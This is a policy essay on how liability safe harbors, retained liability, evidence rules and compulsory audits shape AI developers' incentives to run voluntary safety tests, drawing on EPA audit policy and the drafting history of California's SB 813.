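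Ramakrishnan reasons from incentives and from experience with lawsuits over toxic substances, and does not show how many tests AI developers have skipped. Large developers run many tests that no law requires, and they use the results in court. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a 2025 lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI answered that it had done "thorough testing" of GPT-4o, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. A defense like that gives developers much more reason to run tests they expect a model to pass than tests they expect it to fail.

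### One discovery under three rules

Suppose a developer has run all the required tests on a new model, and an engineer proposes a voluntary one to check whether the model can break into the computers that control water plants. The test would cost $1 million, and there is a one-in-five chance that the model has this capability. If it does, there is a 10% chance that a criminal will use it in an attack that costs other people $500 million. A $5 million safeguard would reduce that chance to 2%.

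The test is worthwhile for society. Without it, the expected harm is $10 million. Testing, and adding the safeguard if necessary, costs an average of $2 million and reduces the expected harm to $2 million.

Now suppose that victims would have a 30% chance of winning a negligence case if there were no record of the capability. If the developer had found the capability, the record would raise that chance to 90%. This would be true even if the developer had added the safeguard, because the victims' lawyers could argue that the developer should never have released the model. The table gives the developer's expected costs, excluding punitive damages.

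| Rule | No voluntary test | Test, and add the safeguard if needed | Test, and ignore the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $3m | $3.8m | $10m |
| Safe harbor that the developer loses by being reckless | $0 | At least $2m | $10m |
| Negligence, with protection for findings reported and fixed | $3m | $2.6m | $10m |

Under ordinary negligence, the developer saves $0.8 million by not running the test. Once it knows about the capability, though, liability gives it a strong reason to add the safeguard. Whether it tests also depends on how juries treat a developer that finds a danger and responds sensibly. If the safeguard kept the victims' chance of winning below 50%, the developer would run the test. Negligence law does not punish a company for finding a danger and dealing with it reasonably, so what discourages testing is largely the fear that a jury will punish the company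 anyway.

The safe harbor in the second row makes that penalty worse. A developer that has passed the required tests and knows of no other danger owes nothing. If it runs the engineer's test and finds the capability, it has to buy the safeguard, because releasing the model without one would probably be reckless. Even with the safeguard, a plaintiff could argue that nobody should knowingly take the remaining 2% risk. The test can only cost the developer money, so the developer has less reason to run it than under ordinary negligence.

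Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that SB 813 would discourage deployers from examining certified systems. They described a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends its vehicles out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill as introduced, the pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. If the bill had made an exception for recklessness as well as for intentional misconduct, the family would have had a good claim, but a cautious company would have had even more reason not to look for problems.

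Unconditional immunity would entirely remove the legal penalty for knowing about a risk, but also the legal incentive to prevent the attack. It would help most at a company where engineers already want to run a test for other reasons but lawyers object.

The third rule works better in this example. The developer must report the capability to a government agency and add the safeguard. Victims can still sue, but they cannot use the record of the test, so their chance of winning stays at 30%. If the developer hides or ignores the finding, victims can use the record. The developer therefore runs the test. But if the safeguard cost more than $7 million, the developer would again prefer not to test, even though the safeguard would prevent $40 million of expected harm if the capability existed.

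### Polluters that report themselves

Factories have a similar reason to avoid looking for their own violations of environmental law. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted an Audit Policy to encourage them to look. EPA (2021) explains that a company must find a violation voluntarily, disclose it promptly, correct it and prevent it from happening again. In return, the company gets several benefits:

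- If it meets all nine of the policy's conditions, EPA waives the whole of the penalty that reflects how serious the violation was.
- If it meets every condition except finding the violation through a systematic process such as an audit, it gets a 75% reduction, according to FedCenter, a website on environmental compliance.
- EPA will not recommend criminal prosecution or routinely ask for the company's audit reports.

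EPA can still collect the money the company saved by breaking the law. The company has 21 days to report a violation and usually 60 days to correct it. The policy does not cover repeat violations, or violations that caused serious harm or may have put the public in imminent danger. It reduces only government penalties, so people injured by the pollution can still sue.

Toffel and Short found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) that companies that reported their own violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance, while regulators moved enforcement resources away from them. In a 2008 working paper, an earlier version of the study, they compared 688 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had reported their own violations with facilities that had not, matching them by industry and by their inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two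 years.

| Facilities that reported themselves | Accidental toxic releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All | Down 20% | Down 17% |
| With a clean recent record | Down 23% | Down 23% |
| With recent violations or enforcement actions | No clear change | No clear change |

The facilities that most needed to improve did not clearly do so. The improvement at the others may also have had another cause, such as a better manager hired shortly before the facility reported itself. Facilities also report their own accidental releases, so some of the drop could reflect less complete reporting. The study compares facilities that came forward with those that did not, so it cannot show how many would have audited themselves without the policy.

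Inspectors still visited the facilities that had reported themselves, though less often. Toffel and Short also cite earlier research showing that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently scrutinized them more. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes related work by Short, who found that companies' commitments to police themselves improved compliance under certain conditions, and that watching companies worked better than warning them. Self-reporting therefore seems to work alongside inspection and may not work without it. A safe harbor for AI that replaced outside scrutiny with voluntary reports would remove a reason for companies to be honest.

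### When states offered more protection

Many states passed their own laws to encourage environmental audits, and some went much further than EPA. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared the effects of these laws on toxic emissions from 93 industries between 1989 and 2003. Some laws made audit reports "privileged", so nobody could use them as evidence in certain legal proceedings. Others reduced or removed the penalties for violations that a company reported itself.

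| Protection | Estimated change in toxic emissions |
|---|---|
| Privilege for audit reports | Down 8.1% to 15.7% |
| Reduced penalties, for small businesses only | Down 8.7% to 11% |
| Complete immunity from penalties | Up 4.5% to 11.7% |

Each range gives the results of two statistical models. Reducing penalties for businesses of every size had a weaker and less certain effect. Guerrero and Innes conclude that privilege and limited penalty reductions encouraged companies to audit themselves, while complete immunity weakened their reasons to prevent pollution. The immunity finding is some of the most direct evidence for the critics' prediction that people take less care when they no longer face penalties.

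However, the effects of privilege and immunity are hard to separate, because 20 of the 22 states with immunity laws also had privilege, and only four states had privilege without immunity. By these estimates, a state with both would have reduced its emissions by about 4%. States also chose which laws to pass, and the study could adjust for only some of the differences between them.

The theory behind the study suggests that the environmental bargain would be hard to copy in AI. Let *r* be the chance that an inspector finds an unreported violation, *f* the full fine and *f*ₛ the reduced fine for a company that reports itself. A company gains by reporting only if *f*ₛ is less than *rf*. If *p* is the chance that there is a violation to find, and the audit does not otherwise change the company's behavior, an audit pays for itself only if it costs less than

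*p*(*rf* − *f*ₛ)

California's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation. Suppose the engineer's test has a one-in-five chance of revealing a violation, and the state would discover half of all violations without the developer's help. Waiving the whole fine would then be worth $100,000 to the developer, a tenth of what the test costs. Even if the state discovered every violation, the waiver would be worth only $200,000. And a dangerous capability might not violate any law. To reward developers for finding such a capability, a legislature would probably have to protect them from lawsuits, at the victims' expense.

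### Protecting a finding without hiding it from victims

The mildest protection is to keep voluntary test results from the public. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors and developers could publish summaries or redacted reports and give the full versions to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. This protects trade secrets and avoids teaching criminals how to exploit a model. Victims lose little if a court can still order the developer to hand over the full report. But for the same reason, this protection does little to reduce the legal risk developers take on when their tests reveal a danger.

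A stronger protection would limit how lawyers can use the record. American federal courts already do this for repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs cannot use a safety measure that a company took after an accident to prove earlier negligence, though they can use it for some other purposes. The rule would not help the developer in the example, which ran its test and added its safeguard before the attack. A legislature could write a similar rule for voluntary findings. Victims might use a finding to prove that the model was capable of the attack, but not that the developer had been careless. If the finding then raised their chance of winning from 30% to only 45%, the developer would still run the test.

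A complete ban on using the record would be much harder on victims. If the attack happened despite the safeguard, they would recover an average of $150 million of their $500 million loss, compared with $450 million if they could use the record. The ban would reduce the overall chance of an attack from 2% to 0.4% if it persuaded the developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped. But if the developer would have run the test anyway, the victims would lose their best evidence without the ban making an attack less likely. This could happen often, because frontier developers already do a good deal of voluntary testing.

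Victims may also have trouble replacing that evidence. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent evaluators used to work for the large developers and may still own shares in them. They also depend on developers' cooperation to study new models. If victims cannot use the developer's own findings, their lawyer may therefore struggle to find an expert who knows the model well and is willing to testify against the company.

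A developer could exploit a broad ban by labeling ordinary safety records as voluntary test results. State audit laws limited this problem by excluding documents that other laws required, and companies typically lost the privilege if they did not diligently correct a violation. An inspector can still measure a factory's pollution when its audit report is secret, but a developer may withdraw or change a model after an attack. A law that protects the developer's findings should therefore also require it to keep the tested version and its usage logs.

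Legislatures could instead increase damages for developers that neglect testing. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit might pay extra if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent independent evaluators. In the example, raising damages by about 27% for a developer that skipped the test would be enough to make testing cheaper than skipping it, and victims would keep all their evidence. This would not work under a full safe harbor, where there would be no damages to increase. It would also have little effect on a company that could not pay even ordinary damages, which is one reason Ramakrishnan suggests making directors and officers personally liable in some catastrophes.

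Courts could also reduce the advantage developers gain by not testing if they made victims less dependent on developers' records. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has clearly malfunctioned, its victims should be able to take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Residents poisoned by a water utility's AI agent could then reach a jury even if the agent's developer had never tested for false sensor readings. The rule would help less in cases of misuse, because a model that helps a criminal may be working as designed.

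Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to avoid bad news, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent bodies checking that they do. In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for regulating AI by building on tort law because the most dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but now writes that they are emerging. A safe harbor is a poor substitute for such a requirement. If the test in the example were compulsory, the developer could not avoid the cost of a safeguard by staying ignorant, and nobody would have to take evidence away from victims to get the developer to run the test.

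Regulators can only require tests they have thought of. Any further test an engineer thinks of would remain voluntary, and fear of creating a record could still stop the developer from running it. That is a good reason to protect findings from tests beyond the required ones, provided the developer reports and fixes the problems, but it does not justify protecting a developer that did not look for problems.

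## Designing protection that still rewards extra testing

A safe harbor can remove only part of a developer's liability. Its drafters can leave the developer paying some of the damages, make the protection easier to defeat in court, or withdraw it when circumstances change. These limits preserve some of the incentive for extra testing that full protection would remove. But they also weaken the protection, and a developer that sees little value in it may skip even the required tests.

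### How much liability the developer must keep

The simplest limit is a fixed share of retained liability. Suppose a developer that qualifies for the safe harbor must still pay a share *s* of any damages. In the earlier example, the required tests cost $2 million and leave a 3% chance of a $500 million accident, while the full set costs $7 million and leaves a 1% chance. If victims always collect what the law allows, a strictly liable developer expects these total costs:

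- $2 million + *s* × $15 million if it runs only the required tests
- $7 million + *s* × $5 million if it runs the full set

The full set is cheaper only if *s* is more than half. Under negligence, if a jury would regard the full set as reasonable care, a developer that runs it owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $7 million. Stopping at the required tests then costs more if *s* is above one third.

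The developer has to keep a larger share if some victims never collect, for instance because they cannot trace the cause of their injuries.

| Share of harm that leads to payment without a safe harbor | Share the developer must keep under strict liability | Share it must keep under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Over 50% | Over 33% |
| 75% | Over 67% | Over 44% |
| 40% | No share is enough | Over 83% |
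| 10% | No share is enough | No share is enough |

When only one harm in ten leads to payment, the extra testing costs the developer $5 million and saves it at most $1.5 million in damages. Retained liability can then discourage the developer from using the safe harbor at all. With no tests and no protection, the developer expects to pay $3 million. Under strict liability, qualifying for the safe harbor costs $2 million plus *s* × $1.5 million, where *s* is the share of liability the developer keeps. This is cheaper only if *s* is less than two thirds.

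No share of liability achieves both aims in this example. Wherever the safe harbor leads a developer to run required tests that it would otherwise skip, liability is too weak to make the extra tests worth their cost. The result would change if the extra tests cost $600,000 instead of $5 million. With one harm in ten still leading to payment, a strictly liable developer that kept between 60% and 80% of its liability would then run both the required and the extra tests. It would run no tests with full liability, and only the required ones with full protection. But a legislature would have trouble finding that range, because it depends on costs and risks that differ between developers and are hard for outsiders to measure.

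Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, argued that developers of frontier models should be strictly liable for the harm their models cause. He wanted them to bear the residual risk, the danger that remains after they have taken every precaution on the list. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, Weil objected that SB 1047 tied liability to particular precautions, which gave developers less reason to invent better ones.

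### How SB 813 lost its immunity

Drafters can also preserve liability by making the protection less certain. The developer in the earlier example sees an even chance that a jury would want more than the required tests. Without a safe harbor, stopping at those tests would cost it an expected $9.5 million, so it runs the full set for $7 million.

The affirmative defense in the March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have cut the cost of stopping to $2 million, and the developer would have stopped. After the April hearing, Senator McNerney replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a plaintiff could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it.

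A presumption of this kind may change little at trial, since a plaintiff who alleges negligence already has to prove it. It would probably matter most to plaintiffs who have little evidence beyond the accident itself. The bill did not specify how strong the contrary evidence had to be. If a certificate reduced the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 40%, stopping at the required tests would cost the developer $8 million, so it would still run the full set. At 30%, stopping would cost $6.5 million, and the developer would stop. The threshold is one in three, the same as the retained share under negligence, because a one-in-three chance of paying the full damages costs as much on average as paying a third of them for certain.

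The bill stalled with the presumption still in it. BillTrack50 records that a committee held it on May 23, 2025. Its sponsor, Fathom, kept pursuing the original bargain. In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom was looking for legislators in other states to introduce voluntary certification bills that would give companies some legal immunity for proving they met safety standards.

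When SB 813 returned in January 2026, it no longer included the protection. A new state commission would designate the certifiers, now called IVOs, but a certificate would have no stated effect on a lawsuit. The Senate's floor analysis quotes TechNet, a trade group that had opposed the original version, complaining that the new one "lacks clear incentives". A voluntary scheme that offers no protection in court needs some other incentive, such as customers who prefer certified systems.

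Amendments in July 2026 added a provision on lawsuits back into the bill. They are printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system against a standard published by the commission would be relevant evidence but would not settle the case. On August 24, legislators removed the commission and its standards from the bill. The clause then referred to an "identified" standard instead of a "published" one, according to the bill versions on CalMatters' Digital Democracy site.

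The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces as Chapter 179 of the Statutes of 2026, keeps that wording. Section 8898.4 makes "the fact that an audit has been performed" in accordance with an identified standard relevant to the lawsuit but not conclusive. Under the same section, the law does not create liability solely because someone failed to comply with a standard.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of a certificate or audit on an injury claim | What extra testing earns the developer in court |
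|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats any claim except intentional misconduct | Nothing |
| May 2025 | Court presumes reasonable care until it finds contrary evidence | An answer to the plaintiff's evidence, and fewer accidents to pay for |
| January 2026 | None stated | The same as under ordinary law |
| July 2026 | Relevant evidence, whether the audit used a minimum or an advanced standard | The same, plus official evidence of exceeding the minimum |
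| As enacted, September 2026 | Relevant evidence | The same as under ordinary law |

The final version preserves almost all of the reward for extra testing but adds little to it. Its wording also makes the existence of an audit relevant without mentioning the result. A developer could therefore point out that it had commissioned an audit even if the auditor found serious problems, though the plaintiff's lawyer would presumably want the jury to hear about those problems.

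The last amendments also changed what an audit examines. In the August 24 version, a covered audit would have assessed whether an AI system met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements of state law. In the enacted version, it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so an auditor can find that a company has excellent controls without learning whether its model is dangerous.

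### When a voluntary audit becomes expected

The Business Software Alliance warned on August 25 that the evidence clause could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation". Once courts must treat an audit as relevant, a company may buy one to protect itself even if it sees no safety benefit. The group also complained that the bill left unclear who would identify the standards, what process they would use, and how a court would decide which standard applied.

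The pressure to buy an audit could be considerable. Suppose a developer that runs only the required tests has a 20% chance of losing a lawsuit after an accident, and a $500,000 audit would reduce that to 15%. With $15 million of expected harm, the audit would save the developer $750,000 in expected liability, which is more than its price. If audits became so common that a jury held the lack of one against the developer, its chance of losing without an audit might rise to 30%, and the audit would then save it $2.25 million. The audit makes an accident less likely only if the auditor finds a problem and the developer fixes it.

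The group asked for a rule that the absence of an audit, a decision not to hire an IVO, or a failure to follow an identified standard could not by itself establish negligence. The enacted text covers the failure to follow a standard, but it does not stop a plaintiff's lawyer from asking why the developer never had an audit.

The objection is a reasonable complaint about the clause's vagueness but a weak argument against having the clause. Negligence law has always pushed companies to adopt precautions that become common, and this pressure keeps them from stopping at the legal minimum. The greater danger is that companies will buy the cheapest audit a jury might accept. A clear list of standards would reduce that danger and address much of the group's complaint.

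### Protection that depends on the size of the harm

Ball prefers full protection against misuse claims because it gives developers the strongest reason to join, but suggests two weaker variants. One would replace full protection with a rebuttable presumption covering all tort claims. The developer in the water utility case would then have a presumption in its favor against the residents' claim, which Ball's main plan leaves unaffected. Ball admits that a presumption might be too weak to persuade some companies to join.

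Ball's other variant keeps the full protection but limits it to smaller harms, such as incidents with less than $500 million of property damage or with deaths below some number. Above the threshold, the developer would have either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This is the reverse of Illinois's SB 3444, which protected developers only when the damage was enormous. Ball's variant makes more sense because developers could still be liable for the accidents that the public most needs them to prevent.

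However, a sharp threshold gives developers odd incentives. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an accident, and the developer has no protection above $500 million.

| Effect of a precaution | Expected harm it prevents | Expected damages it saves the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the accident's cost from $600m to $450m | $1.5m | $6m |
| Cuts the accident's cost from $450m to $50m | $4m | $0 |

The developer would spend too much on the first precaution and nothing on the second. A presumption above the threshold would make the jump smaller, and so would a rule that gradually raised the developer's share of the damages as the harm grew.

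The threshold also suits rich companies better than poor ones. A start-up with $50 million in assets could lose everything in a $100 million accident. Ball's variant would protect it from liability for that accident, where liability most affects its behavior, and expose it only to claims it could never pay in full.

The law would also have to define an incident. If criminals used one model to steal $60,000 from each of 10,000 people, the total loss would be $600 million, but every individual theft would fall far below the threshold. Ball also notes that nobody knows the size of a loss for certain without litigation, which the safe harbor is supposed to avoid. The statute would have to name a neutral body to estimate the damage before the victims could sue.

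### Exclusions for recklessness and deceit

An exclusion takes protection away from developers that behave especially badly. SB 813's original defense excluded only intentional misconduct. The three advocacy groups that criticized it told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that if an armed AI drone accidentally shot down a passenger plane, the developer of a certified system would owe nothing unless it had meant to destroy the plane. They feared that a developer under commercial pressure could recklessly cut corners. Ball's plan would exclude reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.

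An exclusion for recklessness gives developers no reason to look for unknown dangers. An exclusion for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care, can apply to a developer that never looked, but it is unlikely to reward testing beyond a certified minimum. In the example, the extra testing would be worth its cost only if the developer thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that a court would find it grossly negligent to stop at the required tests. A certificate that the developer had met an approved standard would make such a finding hard to obtain.

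Excluding deceit from the safe harbor makes the required tests more trustworthy. In an earlier example, a developer could save $1.2 million by training its model to pass a test instead of repairing the fault. Suppose it also told the certifier that it had made the repair. If it lost the protection for lying, it would be liable for $30 million of expected harm whenever a court discovered the lie. Any chance of discovery above 4% would make the repair cheaper, provided that victims could collect in full without the safe harbor. The exclusion would be less useful against a developer that openly trained its model on similar questions and let the certifier draw the wrong conclusion. The rules should therefore require developers to disclose how they prepared a model for its tests.

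### Higher tiers for more testing

A safe harbor could give more protection to developers that test more. Suppose the required tests removed half of a developer's liability and the full set removed all of it. Under strict liability, if victims always collected what the law allowed, a developer would expect to pay $9.5 million if it ran only the required tests and $7 million if it ran the full set. The extra testing would save the developer money as long as the lower tier left it with more than a third of its liability. With only one tier, the safe harbor would have to leave it with more than half. But under the two-tier design, victims of accidents that happened despite full testing would recover nothing.

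Tiers of legal protection are worth little to a developer that expects to pay for few of the harms it causes. If only one harm in ten led to payment, removing all its remaining liability would save it at most $1.5 million, while the extra testing would cost $5 million. A higher tier would then have to bring the developer more than $3.5 million in other benefits, such as from government contracts.

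The mid-2026 versions of SB 813 relied on this kind of recognition, with two tiers of standards, neither of which gave immunity. A "minimum compliance standard" would show whether a system met the requirements of state law. An "advanced safety standard" would show whether it substantially exceeded them, followed emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results. Independent experts could submit advanced standards for the commission to consider, so an engineer with a better test would have had a way to get it recognized. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the higher tier would give developers that exceeded the minimum "a credible way to show it".

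This was a promising way to distinguish developers that barely passed from those that did much more, which an ordinary certificate does not do. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the state could run it, arguing that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. TechNet objected that California's definition of substantially exceeding compliance would add to a patchwork of state rules, and pointed to a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot program in Connecticut. Legislators removed both tiers on August 24.

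Even a well-run higher tier would stop rewarding extra testing once a developer had qualified for it. It could also tempt developers to shop for a lenient certifier at each tier. A commission could reduce the first problem by publishing each developer's test results, so that customers could compare developers within a tier.

### Standards that expire or tighten

The March 2025 version of SB 813 limited a certifier's designation to three years and required each certifier's plan to specify how long its certificates would last. The Attorney General could also revoke a designation if new technology made the certifier's methods obsolete.

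The defense required a valid certificate at the time of the injury, so a developer would lose protection once a system's certificate expired, even if the system had passed every test at release. Developers would therefore have reason to retest old versions or persuade customers to replace them. The requirement would work badly for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

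Expiry makes developers keep up with the standard but does not by itself reward them for exceeding it. A promise by the government to tighten the standard can provide that reward. Suppose the extra testing in the example will become compulsory for protection next year, and the whole $5 million pays for tools that the developer can reuse. Building the tools a year early costs the developer only the return it could have earned on the money, perhaps $500,000, and reduces this year's expected harm by $10 million. Assuming victims always collect, a strictly liable developer would therefore build the tools early even if it kept just 5% of its liability. With full protection it would wait, because it would gain nothing from preventing the harm.

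The government has to announce any tightening of the standard independently of what any one developer does. If it raises the standard to match the best current practice, a developer that tests more this year may face a costlier requirement next year, and so may choose not to show what is possible. A market leader might welcome a higher standard that its rivals would struggle to meet, but it would then have a reason to promote tests that hurt rivals more than they improve safety.

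Frequent updates require staff. The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have required the commission to review its standards at least once a year. The July amendments changed this to "regularly" so that the commission would not be constantly reviewing standards as their number grew. The enacted law also says "regularly", but it applies the duty to the state's requirements and criteria for IVOs and sets no fixed interval for revising the tests that IVOs use. Even a year is a long time between revisions, since the UK's AI Security Institute saw its hardest cyber test go from unsolved to routinely solved within months.

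### Withdrawing a certificate after new evidence

A certificate can become misleading before it expires if customers use the model in ways nobody tested or a researcher discovers how to disable its safeguards. Ball would let a certifier withdraw protection from a developer that stopped complying with the certifier's standards. The March 2025 version of SB 813 went further on disclosure by requiring certifiers to plan how developers would report newly detected risks and incidents to them.

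The January 2026 version described continuing supervision in more detail. The commission would consider whether a certifier could monitor the risks created when someone modified a certified model, check that existing safeguards still worked, order corrections, and revoke the certificate if the company did not make them in time. By then a certificate no longer gave any legal protection, so a developer whose certificate was revoked would have lost only the recognition.

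Withdrawing protection rewards a developer for fixing faults the certifier knows about, but it can punish the developer for reporting faults the certifier doesn't know about. Suppose a developer with full protection discovers a fault six months after release. If it tells the certifier, it loses protection for the two months the repair takes, which could cost it $2.5 million if expected harm is $15 million a year. If it says nothing, and the certifier has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the fault and suspending the certificate, the expected cost is $250,000.

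A grace period for developers that report promptly would remove most of that penalty, but anyone injured during the repair would have no claim. A better rule would suspend protection only for injuries caused by the reported fault. The developer would still have a strong reason to repair the fault quickly or switch off the affected feature, and would lose much less by reporting it. A developer that concealed the fault should lose its protection from the day it found out.

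Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a developer would have stayed protected until its certifier finished decertifying the system. An agency could instead let certifiers suspend a certificate immediately when the danger is serious, and let the developer appeal afterward. Developers would reasonably worry about losing millions of dollars of protection over a false alarm, so the agency would need to decide appeals within days.

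### Compulsory testing without protection

All of these designs try to preserve an incentive that the safe harbor weakens. The three groups that opposed SB 813 in 2025 suggested avoiding the problem by requiring developers to accept regulation, as legislatures do for other products that can cause substantial harm. They acknowledged that there were other ways to persuade developers, but thought a requirement was best.

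The next table compares that approach with a safe harbor that leaves the developer with 60% of its liability. It uses the original costs and strict liability, and assumes that developers obey the compulsory rule.

| Share of harm that leads to payment without a safe harbor | Safe harbor with 60% retained liability | Compulsory tests with full liability |
|---|---|---|
| Under 9.5% | No tests | Required tests |
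| 9.5% to 50% | Required tests | Required tests |
| 50% to 83% | Required tests | All tests |
| Over 83% | All tests | All tests |

Compulsory testing does at least as well in every row, and victims keep their whole claim, but the comparison depends on enforcement. The required tests cost a developer $2 million and, if one harm in twenty leads to payment, save it only $750,000 in expected damages. The expected fine for skipping them must therefore exceed $1.25 million. A fine of $1 million, the most that Illinois's SB 315 allows for a first violation, would be too small even if the state caught every violator. The $3 million maximum for later violations would be enough if the state caught more than about 42% of them. A safe harbor based on an affirmative defense needs less policing, because a developer that wants the protection has to prove that it qualifies.

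Ball gives another reason to keep the scheme voluntary. Some people think ordinary liability is less burdensome than certification and better at reducing harm. Ball says letting each company choose between them would be "a kind of market test" of that view. But a company's choice shows only which system is cheaper for the company. The people its model might injure have no part in the decision, so if companies rushed to join, it could mean that certification works well or that the required tests cost much less than the liability they replace.

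Legislatures, including California's with SB 53, have so far preferred to impose duties on AI developers rather than offer them legal protection in exchange for testing. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, promoted the amended bill as "No liability". That meant the bill would not create new liability for developers when harm occurred, and it left victims' existing claims unchanged.

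Proposals in 2026 would have required more. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer had complied with the law and whether its safety framework was adequate, so a developer could not pass just by following a weak framework of its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the same month that qualified outsiders should have to test powerful models for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

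A state could combine compulsory testing with the surviving part of SB 813. Illinois's law will require large developers to hire an auditor, and California's lets a jury hear about an audit without being bound by it. Under both rules, a developer would have to meet the minimum even if it had little fear of a lawsuit, and it could still use the results of extra testing to persuade a jury that it had been careful.
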